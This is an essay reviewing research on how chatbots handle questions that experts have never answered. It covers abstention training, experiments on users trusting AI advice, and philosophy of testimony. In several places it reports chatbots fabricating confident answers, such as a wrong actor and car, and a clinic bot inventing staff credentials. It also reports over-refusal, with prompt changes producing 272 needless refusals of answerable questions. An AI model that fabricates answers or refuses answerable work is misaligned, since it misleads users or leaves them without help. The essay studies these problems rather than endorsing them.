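Models can also learn to explain why they aren't answering. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for abstaining on an unanswerable question and for correctly saying what is missing. During training, the model abstained more often on unanswerable questions, explained its abstentions better, and became somewhat more accurate on answerable ones. A person with a silent question needs this kind of reply. But the grader has to know what is missing, which for the tea and the tablet means knowing that no researcher has studied the combination.

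### Do the gains carry over to silent questions?

Tests of abstention do include questions with no correct answer, but usually because researchers removed it. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models answer multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct option present and once with a wrong option in its place. Comparing the two shows whether a model abstains because the answer is missing or just abstains often. But the answer is still in the scientific paper behind the question, so a model may remember it and notice that it isn't among the options, which it can't do when experts have left the question unanswered.

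Questions based on retrieved documents come closer, since a search about the tea and the tablet would return relevant pages that don't settle the matter. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains models to answer only when the documents contain enough evidence. On answerable questions, the rate of unsupported answers was 8.3%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained only to answer. On separate sets of unanswerable questions, the rate was 9.5%, compared with 10.1% for an older kind of abstention training. This is the most encouraging result for a chatbot that searches the web, provided it answers only from what it finds.

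Other results are weaker. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a small program that learned from one set of questions when to abstain. On a different test, it scored 0.682, while the unmodified model scored 0.702 when the prompt offered abstaining as an option. Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe got worse at spotting errors when they trained it on one kind of question and tested it on another. A probe for silent questions would have the same problem, because it would have to learn from other questions.

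Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, avoid part of the problem by setting their cutoff without any unanswerable examples from the new subject. They compared how models reason about solvable maths problems and about the same problems with information removed, and picked out 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". For a new subject, they measure how densely these phrases appear when a model works on solvable problems. With 99 such problems and a 5% limit on stopping solvable problems by mistake, they would set the cutoff at the fifth-highest density. If the density later exceeds the cutoff, the system stops the reasoning and can abstain.

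The method is guaranteed to interrupt no more than 5% of solvable problems, as long as they resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, but it isn't guaranteed to catch the unsolvable ones. Xie and colleagues report gains across maths and science, with the largest in maths. The method could work on silent questions, but only if models write down their doubts about them, as they often do on problems with missing details.

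None of these studies tests silent questions, so any support for the methods here is by analogy. Researchers could test them with the bacteria experiment described earlier, which pairs unmeasured growth temperatures with equally obscure measured ones. They would adjust each method until the model answered the same share of questions about measured temperatures, then compare how often it gave a definite figure for the unmeasured ones. A method that only made the model more cautious overall would show no advantage.

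### What does a needless "I don't know" cost?

It's easy to make a model abstain on silent questions by making it abstain on nearly everything. A small change to the prompt can push models in that direction. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models and found that adding one kind of example to the prompt, a question that a radiology report couldn't answer, led to 272 new refusals of questions that the reports did answer. The models' earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.75 for the questions they kept answering, a difference small enough to be chance. About three quarters of the earlier answers to the refused questions had scored at least 0.5.

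Silent questions are probably rare, so making a model more cautious about every question can block more right answers than bad ones. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions, of which 100 are silent, and the model gives an unsupported answer to every silent one. A stricter cutoff stops all 100, but it also blocks 5% of the other 9,900 answers. If 90% of those blocked answers were right, the cutoff blocks about 445 right answers and 150 bad ones in total. Even if a bad answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the gain and the loss roughly cancel.

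The usual scoring also treats abstaining as neutral, which suits someone who can ask a pharmacist instead. For people with nobody else to ask, going without an answer has its own cost. If abstaining is worth v instead of 0, and an error costs L, answering is the better choice when

p > (L + v) / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold drops from 75% to 50% if going without an answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (v = −1). If the person would otherwise act on their own guess, the penalty cancels out, and the model's answer helps whenever it is more likely to be right than that guess.

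Zong and colleagues give the example of someone hurt in an accident who asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched legal dramas should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. A chatbot that always replied "consult a lawyer" would be useless to that person.

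This argument for answering is weaker for silent questions. The court's deadline is in a statute, so the model may well have learned it, but it has much less information about a combination that nobody has studied. People also often have a safe choice once they know there is no answer. They can file the claim today, or skip the tea until they have asked a pharmacist. A reply that explains the gap and suggests the safe choice makes v positive, which raises the threshold for giving a verdict. The hard cases are those with no safe choice, as when a pregnant woman has to decide whether to keep taking a medicine that is untested in pregnancy but dangerous to stop. She needs to hear what doctors do know about the risks on each side, because a bare "I don't know" leaves her to guess.

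## How does a model's answer change people's willingness to say "I don't know"?

If a chatbot answers a question it should have declined, the reader can still conclude that they don't know. People seem to do this much less often once they can get an answer from an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from five experiments with 3,132 people.

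### Six questions about films

Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, so a language model would have little text to learn from. The questions resemble those that experts leave unanswered in that way, although anyone can answer them by watching the film.

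Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as declining, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. Some participants had no AI, while others could get a reply from Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. When asked what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, it once replied that Monica, "played by Monica Bellucci", drives an Alfa Romeo. Paola Cortellesi plays Monica, who drives a blue Toyota.

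In Study 1a, participants queried the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. For Study 1b, the researchers recorded three replies to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked for help. They reused these replies in the later studies. Study 2 added questions about confidence, and Studies 2 to 4 paid some participants for accuracy. In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically, much as summaries now do in search engines.

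| Study | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among unpaid participants in Study 2, average confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Participants' confidence roughly matched their accuracy without AI but was about 66 points too high with it.

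Participants who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up an answer that would have been correct. In Study 4, the share of wrong answers among unpaid participants rose from 38% to 92%.

Even the few right answers may have come largely from the AI. Two of the 18 recorded replies contained answers the researchers accepted (a green turtle and a white uniform). Someone who copied every reply could therefore have scored up to 11% on average, about the same as unpaid participants with AI.

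### What payment changed

Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% confident. In Study 2, paid participants' confidence with AI averaged 73.5 out of 100, so answering must usually have seemed worthwhile.

At the average rates in the three paid studies, someone with AI would lose 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, someone without it would lose 3 to 7 cents, and someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

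Payment made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question. In Studies 3 and 4, payment cut the share of wrong answers among people who had access to the AI by 12 to 13 percentage points. The shares of right answers and "I don't know" answers each rose by about half that amount.

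But even with payment, people with AI declined to answer far less often than people without it. Where payment clearly made people decline more often, it added only 6 to 9 points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase declining, but less so among people with access to AI. They found no sign of this weaker effect in any of the three studies. The payments were tiny, though, and people might behave differently with a week's wages or their health at stake.

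### Was it unreasonable to trust the AI?

Because the advice was nearly always wrong, Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Someone whose usual chatbot is mostly right had some reason to expect a right answer here, and a person with a good source ought to say "I don't know" less often. (Whether a good track record justifies believing a particular answer is a separate question.)

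In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed the question about Monica's car but got most of the others right, so people who followed their advice would probably have scored higher than people without AI. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

The experiments also lack a comparison with wrong answers from another source, such as a stranger's note, so they can't rule out that any ready answer would make people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people normally give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. That suggests AI advice influences people more, but the one-third figure comes from different tasks. All six questions were also film trivia, where a wrong answer has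 no consequences beyond the experiment.

### Do people check when they can?

*The Decision to Verify* recorded whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues didn't do. In its experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a button for searching the web. The chatbot, built on GPT-4.1, was right on half of the questions each person saw. A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened.

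About 28% of them opened no other page. Excluding pages from other AI tools, 82 people visited websites on all six questions and 63 on none, so checking looks more like a personal habit than a response to the question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit websites. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Visiting more websites did not predict accuracy either. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of them than usual. The advantage may therefore come from traits of the people who use several tools.

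Checking is probably rarer in everyday life than in this study. The search button was a constant reminder, participants knew that the extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey left after learning that they had to install the extension. But some participants may have checked in another browser without being recorded.

Searching doesn't always correct a false belief either. *The Decision to Verify* cites Aslett and colleagues, who found that people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news became 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. It also describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues with medical questions, in which web search made people less likely to accept an AI's answers blindly and improved their accuracy. People with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

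### How wording changes trust

A reader who doesn't check an answer has to judge it by how it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They showed each of 301 people in the United States a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date.

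The researchers also measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. That confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

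In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of the answers. People were least confident in an answer that included "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". They were also more confident when explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words) than when they were short (24 to 34 words), but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

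To see how honest wording affects people, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People judged the reliability of these answers better, but where they also had to answer the questions themselves, they didn't get more right, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of those questions.

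The overconfidence in these experiments may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models were unsure, which lowered the models' accuracy to between 50% and 63%. A participant who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have been overconfident on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

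When experts leave a question unanswered, wording that honestly reflects a model's confidence helps only if that confidence falls. If it stays high, the model will write "I am sure" and mislead the reader more than before.

Good style can also make up for errors in how people rate an answer. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study in which people rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. They may still have noticed some of the errors, but raised their ratings for the writing as much as they lowered them for the mistakes.

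People also often read fast or easy-looking answers as a sign of confidence, according to a study led by Clara Colombatto at the University of Waterloo and described in Digital Citizen's *People may trust AI too much because it sounds confident*. That cue works reasonably well with a colleague, who will probably hesitate over something they have never considered, but a chatbot may produce a guess about the tea and the tablet as quickly as it names the capital of France.

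A chatty manner has a similar effect. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong, according to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). Verification tools helped restore some scepticism. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper article about what appears to be the same experiment, reports 477 participants and says that only about half of people use fact-checking.

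The evidence about friendliness is weaker. *The Decision to Verify* compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". People agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong, which the paper treats as a hidden danger of warmth. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, which would do harm only where the chatbot tends to be wrong.

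### When there is nothing to check against

A person can check a chatbot's answer against what they already know, another source, or what happens next. These checks are all weakest when no source has answered the question.

Someone who asks about the tea and the tablet probably doesn't know how the body handles either, and a little knowledge may not help much. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

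Participants in the same experiment most often said that they relied on agreement between sources, but a data void by definition has no other sources to compare. A second chatbot could agree with the first, but it may only be making the same guess. If the person drinks the tea and gets a headache, they can't tell whether the tea caused it, because they were already taking the tablet for migraines.

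No published experiment seems to have tested people in this position. *The Decision to Verify* comes closest, with a question asking which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. No firm had, so the right choice was "None". When the chatbot was wrong, it named BlackRock. Participants rated this question the hardest of the six for a chatbot and were least confident in their own answers to it. Yet about 62% opened another page, about the same share as for the other questions, so their doubts didn't lead to extra checking.

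That question has a false premise, which is different from being about a topic that experts haven't addressed. People also couldn't answer "I don't know", and the option "None" gave them a hint they wouldn't get from a chatbot.

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who had already searched for the answer to a question without finding one, and having specialists confirm that no source covers it. Some participants would then see a chatbot's definite answer, some would see a reply that nobody has studied the question, and some would see nothing. The researchers would ask everyone what they now believed and how sure they were. They could then see whether the definite answer made people surer than the evidence allows, even without knowing the correct answer.

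A failed search could make people either more or less likely to believe a chatbot's answer. It suggests that the question may have no known answer, which could make people wary of a chatbot that gives one. *The Decision to Verify* found that people who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with it. But someone who trusts chatbots may conclude that this one found what the search engine missed. In the same study, participants with high trust were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions and less likely to look elsewhere.

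## When does being told something justify believing it?

Philosophers use the word testimony for whatever people say or write to inform others, such as evidence in court, a stranger's directions, a train timetable or a friend's account of her holiday. Most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge, according to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), but they disagree about how and when people learn from it. The experiments on chatbots show how readily people believe an answer, but not whether they have good reason to believe it. Much of the argument about that question predates computers.

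### The record of witnesses

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argues that people trust witnesses because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Their belief should be only as strong as that record supports. Hume sees reason for doubt when, for example, witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in the matter, or speak with hesitation or too much force. An unlikely story also needs a better witness. Hume would accept a report of a miracle only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event it describes.

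The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this kind of view reductionism, because it justifies trust in testimony by other sources of knowledge, such as perception and inference. C. A. J. Coady objected in the 1970s that the record Hume relies on is either too small or circular. It is too small if it includes only what a person has observed, because almost everyone has checked only a small fraction of what they have been told. People know even their own birthdays from others, since nobody remembers being born. Including everyone else's observations makes the record far larger but also circular, because we know about most of those observations only through testimony.

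Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that nobody can check testimony as a whole, because children acquire their language and much of their picture of the world by trusting adults. But she argues that a hearer only has to decide whether to believe a particular speaker on a particular matter, and can use everything else they know to do so. Philosophers call her view local reductionism.

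For Fricker, a trustworthy speaker is sincere and competent. A speaker is competent about a claim if the claim would be true were they to assert it sincerely. She chose this wording carefully because, if competence required only that the assertion not be false, any speaker would count as competent whenever the claim happened to be true. Calling a speaker competent would then give us no information about them.

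Fricker thinks listeners should stay alert for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, which they mostly do without noticing, but they needn't investigate every stranger who tells them the time. They may assume sincerity unless they see such signs. They may also assume competence on everyday matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On other topics, they need to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

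Past accuracy is useful evidence, but Fricker prefers to explain why the speaker made this particular assertion. If a reliable friend says she saw a flying saucer, she may be joking, someone may have tricked her, or she may really have seen one. Whether to believe her depends on which explanation is best.

Research on lie detection casts doubt on part of this account, because people who monitor speakers seem to do no better than people who trust them blindly. This is mainly a problem for judging sincerity. A listener who can't spot a liar may still be able to judge competence, for example by knowing that the speaker has never been to Paris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists another objection, that such views demand too much thinking of young children. A three-year-old can't assess her father's competence, yet she seems to learn from him what street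 they live on.

### A default right to believe

Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, drew the opposite lesson from children. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in small children, who learn from experience to limit it. This explains well why people trust each other, but it doesn't prove that they should, since an inborn tendency can be harmful, as the taste for sugar can be.

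Coady argued, without appealing to human nature, that people can understand each other's testimony only if a good deal of it is true. He imagined explorers who meet a community whose reports never match the facts. The explorers hear a word when someone points at a tree, but they also hear it when there is no tree, and they don't reliably hear it when there is one. They could not work out what the word means, or even that these people are making reports. However, a community's testimony could meet Coady's requirement by being right about trees, even if it were wrong about medicine.

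In 1993, Tyler Burge argued that a person may accept a claim that they understand and that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that a message that makes sense probably comes from a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth. Critics reply that liars and cranks make sense too. Language models raise a further problem for the argument, because they can produce intelligible text about a topic without any knowledge of it.

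Anti-reductionist views give people a default right to believe what they are told. A defeater, which is a reason to give up the belief, can override this right. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a neighbour becoming ill after taking the tea with the tablet. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the source, such as learning that whoever vouched for the combination had never looked into it.

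Fricker objects that people have no real default right to believe what they are told if they must constantly look out for defeaters, since that is nearly the same as having to assess the speaker. If they needn't look out for defeaters, she thinks the right permits gullibility. An anti-reductionist can accept that people needn't look out for defeaters in ordinary conversation, where most of what people say is true, but this position is less attractive where errors are common and hard to notice.

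### Taking someone's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, both writing in 2005, thought this debate left out what is special about telling. A photograph of a burnt-out bakery is evidence of a fire whether or not anyone meant to show it, but in Moran's view, someone who tells you about the fire also takes responsibility for the truth of what they say. Hinchman compares telling to an invitation to trust. If you accept the invitation and the story is false, you can complain to the speaker. On this assurance view, the speaker's acceptance of responsibility is itself a reason to believe.

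Jennifer Lackey objects that taking responsibility for a claim does nothing to make it true. A sincere friend with terrible eyesight can vouch for the number of a distant bus and still be wrong. Eavesdroppers raise a different problem. If a reliable colleague tells you that the office will close early, someone who overhears from behind the door has received no assurance but seems to have as much reason to believe it as you do.

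Lackey's own account, in *Learning from Words* (2008), focuses on what the speaker says rather than what the speaker believes. In her best-known case, a teacher called Stella rejects the theory of evolution for religious reasons but considers it her duty to teach it, and does so accurately from good sources. Her pupils come to know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although Stella doesn't believe it and therefore doesn't know it. According to Lackey, the pupils need a reliable statement from Stella, some reason of their own to trust it, and no defeaters.

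Stella's case bears on whether testimony can generate knowledge or only pass it on, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as central. A critic can say that biologists knew the fact and Stella only passed it on. Lackey answers this critic with a stranger case, in which a woman with brain damage sees deer as horses and compulsively lies about what she sees. When a deer looks like a horse to her, she says it is a deer. What she says is reliably true, although nobody earlier in the chain knew anything about the animal. Many readers will doubt that her listeners learn anything from her, and the more they doubt it, the less the case supports the view that testimony can generate knowledge.

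### How to recognise a good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asks why people need a concept of knowledge. He imagines a small group who have to get information from each other to survive. A good informant is available, is likely enough to be right for the purpose, and can be recognised as such. If there may be a tiger nearby, someone up a tree is worth asking because he has a better view and the others can see that he does. A man on the ground who has somehow learned where the tiger is may be just as accurate, but he is no use to the group if nobody can tell that he has this information.

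One objection to Craig's theory of knowledge is that a person can know something even if nobody could recognise that they do. Craig replies that people gradually extended the concept of knowledge beyond its original use. Even if that reply fails, listeners still need a sign that correlates with being right, and a chatbot's fluency is a poor one.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts who disagree. The table applies them to two pharmacists who disagree about a medicine and to a chatbot's answer about the herbal tea and the migraine tablet.

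| Goldman's kind of evidence | Two pharmacists who disagree | A chatbot on the tea and the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments and their replies to criticism | One answers the other's objections | A clear explanation, which a novice can't easily fault |
| Agreement from other experts | Most pharmacists side with one of them | Other chatbots, perhaps trained on the same articles |
| Appraisals by qualified judges, including credentials | One has a specialist qualification | Scores on tests that have answer keys |
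| Interests and biases | One is paid by the maker of the medicine | A company that wants its customers to come back |
| Past record | Earlier advice that worked out well | Right answers to questions that somebody could check |

Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply can come from a skilled debater as easily as from an expert. He also argued that agreement adds little if one adviser merely follows another. When a second adviser agrees with the first, the odds that the first is right should be multiplied by

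chance of agreeing if the first is right ÷ chance of agreeing if the first is wrong

Suppose the first adviser has a 50% chance of being right. If a second pharmacist would agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 30% when the first is wrong, agreement triples the odds and raises the chance to 75%. If a second chatbot would agree 95% and 90% of the time, because it learned from the same text, agreement raises the chance only to about 51%. (These percentages are invented.)

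Goldman thought that novices could sometimes judge an expert by their past record, even without understanding the subject. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation can still see whether the eclipse arrives on time. But some advice is never tested this way, and a record of predicting eclipses doesn't help much with a question on which the astronomer's answers have never been checked.

### Can a chatbot testify?

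All these theories started with human speakers. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, ask whether chatbots can make assertions too, and find three reasons to take the idea seriously. People keep using chatbots because their outputs are often informative. People also distinguish a chatbot's factual claims from its fiction, and worry about falsehoods only in the factual claims. Finally, a chatbot can defend a claim, explain it, or withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

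Williams and Bayne also set out four objections to the view that chatbots make assertions. A chatbot may not understand its words, since it learned them from text. It may have no beliefs or intentions. Ants whose tracks happened to spell out the capital of Chad would not be asserting anything. A chatbot may also be unable to keep track of what its listener believes, and it may not be subject to the norms that govern assertion, such as the norm against asserting what you don't know.

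Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, develop the objection about norms. They argue that anything that makes assertions must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that others must be able to sanction it. Some fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement. But as Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a sanction must be bad for whoever receives it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism but loses nothing when people stop trusting it. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think today's chatbots are different.

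People may lack one reason to trust a chatbot that they have for trusting a pharmacist, who risks her reputation when she guesses. But reputation offers limited protection on questions nobody can check. If the pharmacist wrongly says a tea is safe and no patient ever connects a headache with it, her reputation won't suffer.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion through ethics. A good conversation is a joint activity in which each side takes the other's aims into account, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. Those who receive this respect owe it in return. Almotahari argues that we don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us, and that without it they can't assert in the way people do. Someone who thinks we do owe chatbots some respect could reject the argument's first premise.

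A common reply is that the mental states behind a message don't matter to the listener. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, point out that an airport announcement gives passengers the same information whether a person or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that a message that doesn't depend on cooperation passes on knowledge in a different way, and suggests that models may be like reliable clocks.

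### Who stands behind the answer?

Perhaps the chatbot speaks for somebody else. Williams and Bayne discuss an example by Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. Some chatbots fit this example well. One on the website of a German cosmetic surgery clinic credited the clinic's two managing directors with specialist titles they didn't hold. In May 2026, a court ordered the clinic to stop, though the judgment was not yet final when Eckert (2026) described it in *Liability for AI*. The clinic was an obvious candidate for the father's role, and it could easily have checked its own directors' qualifications.

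Williams and Bayne point out that a general chatbot has no such obvious principal. The company that built the chatbot didn't decide what it would write about the tea, and nobody there knows whether the combination is safe. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating chatbots as proxies leaves gaps in responsibility. In Löhr's view, the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either deny that it speaks or widen our idea of responsibility. A court can make a company pay for a false statement, but that doesn't necessarily give the reader any reason to believe the next one.

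Williams and Bayne prefer a middle category, proto-assertion, modelled on how children gradually learn to assert. A toddler who calls out "dog" isn't yet a full participant in the practice, but is doing more than making noise. The category fits chatbots' mixed abilities well, but it leaves open how far anyone should rely on them, since a toddler can be very reliable about dogs and unreliable about medicines.

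### Treating it as an instrument

We could avoid most of this dispute by treating chatbots as instruments. Mallory (2023) argues that people who talk with a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe but can still learn from it, much as they do from measuring devices and scientific models. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a related view by Ruyant, and adds that the same sentence can be correct in the game and false about the world. Someone therefore has to work out when a claim made in the game can safely be believed outside it.

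People argue with a chatbot, accept its corrections and become annoyed when it is evasive. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that they commit themselves to treating it as a participant in conversation. The paper uses Craig's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer, as developed by Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker). But people also get angry at printers, and habits that suit conversation with people may be a mistake with a machine.

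Treating a chatbot as an instrument doesn't make its answers trustworthy either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that trust in machines normally depends on how people have designed and calibrated them, and that many people let a calculator do their sums. A calculator's makers know which operations it can handle. An oven thermometer has a scale that shows its range, and a cook can test it in boiling water. A chatbot has no marked limit to its reliable range, and when experts have left a question unanswered, there is no established answer to check the chatbot's against.

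*Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that a model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a human witness. The paper predicts that training will preserve broad patterns in the text better than details about where a claim came from or what would undermine it. If so, a model may learn how pharmacists reassure people about teas but lose the qualification that a particular reassurance applied only to chamomile.

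*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people who worry about misplaced trust in models misdescribe the problem, because trust requires a source that can form and revise beliefs, and models cannot do either. On this account, they produce "not what holds, but what fits." This seems too strong in two ways. People can rely too much on something that has no beliefs, such as a stopped clock. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments with Gemma also showed that a confidence signal inside a model can affect whether it answers. That signal may fall short of belief, but it shows that models do more than produce plausible wording.

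### Is it "bullshit"?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is and try to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this distinction to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They define "soft" bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth, and "hard" bullshit as such speech when the speaker also aims to mislead people about the speaker's agenda.

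Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing human-like text. Either way it is indifferent to truth, even when it gets things right. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, if imitating a normal speaker counts as an aim.

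*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) supports the charge that language models are indifferent to truth by arguing that human feedback rewards them for seeming sincere more than for having evidence. That is plausible for answers that raters can't check, but there is little direct evidence for it. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of guessing on obscure facts is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth, though it doesn't show that the model cares about truth.

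In *Output first*, a talk from July 2026, Wyatt sets out three objections by Gunkel and Coghlan to the charge that language models produce "bullshit". First, some developers train their models for correctness, so the models' outputs appear to track the truth. Second, comparing a model with a careless person assumes that the model could have cared. Third, the charge is indiscriminate, because "bullshit" seems a fair word for a list of five articles that a chatbot invented but an odd one for a referee's report that correctly finds the flaws in a paper.

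Wyatt therefore defines bullshit by its results. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. Assertions that are invented or made with too little evidence are more likely to be bullshit, and Wyatt adds that speculating about matters one knows little about usually produces it. This definition suits invented references, which a reader can look up. It is harder to apply to the tea, because if the chatbot guesses "safe" and happens to be right, the answer may further the person's aim of avoiding harm, even though it was as unsupported as a wrong guess would have been.

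Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds the earlier replies to Hicks and colleagues incomplete and offers another. Routledge argues that Hicks and colleagues' critique has implausible implications and that calling chatbots' output bullshit undermines attempts to reduce harm in education. Whichever side is right, the label is a poor guide to whether to believe a chatbot's answer. Hicks and colleagues allow that bullshit can be more accurate than chance, so someone who agrees with them still has to find out how accurate a particular kind of answer is.

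### Artificial authorities

Some philosophers think we should do more than consider what a sufficiently reliable machine tells us. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, builds on Hauswald's work on artificial epistemic authorities. Lange takes from Jäger the definition of an epistemic authority as someone you correctly recognise as much better placed than you to reach your goal in some subject, such as forming true beliefs about X-rays, and as able and willing to help you. Lange thinks that some AI systems could qualify if an authority has to be reliable but doesn't have to hold beliefs.

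Linda Zagzebski has argued that a human authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, and the case for this rests on the authority's record. Suppose an authority gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, you get 60% right, and your errors are independent of the authority's. Out of 100 questions, you will disagree on 42 on average, and the authority will be right on 36 of those. If you overrule the authority in a random half of the disagreements, you will get 75% of the questions right, instead of the 90% you would get by always deferring.

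But the 90% must apply to the question at hand. If the authority were right only half of the time on some group of questions, your own judgement would be the better guide when you disagreed about one of them, but you would still defer if you couldn't recognise that the question belonged to that group.

Lange rejects the idea that an AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, but an AI system may show no such sign. Current chatbots do sometimes decline to answer, so this is no longer entirely true, but a confident guess still lacks the sign. Lange proposes that people should treat an AI's verdict as one reason among others. They should withhold or reconsider their trust if

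- the claim lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- they have a reason of their own that the system probably didn't consider.

Otherwise they may defer. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the standard, though some medical imaging programs come close.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. They allow AI only a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to the summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. The difference between their position and Lange's is small for someone deciding whether to take the tablet, because neither gives a general chatbot authority over an untested combination.

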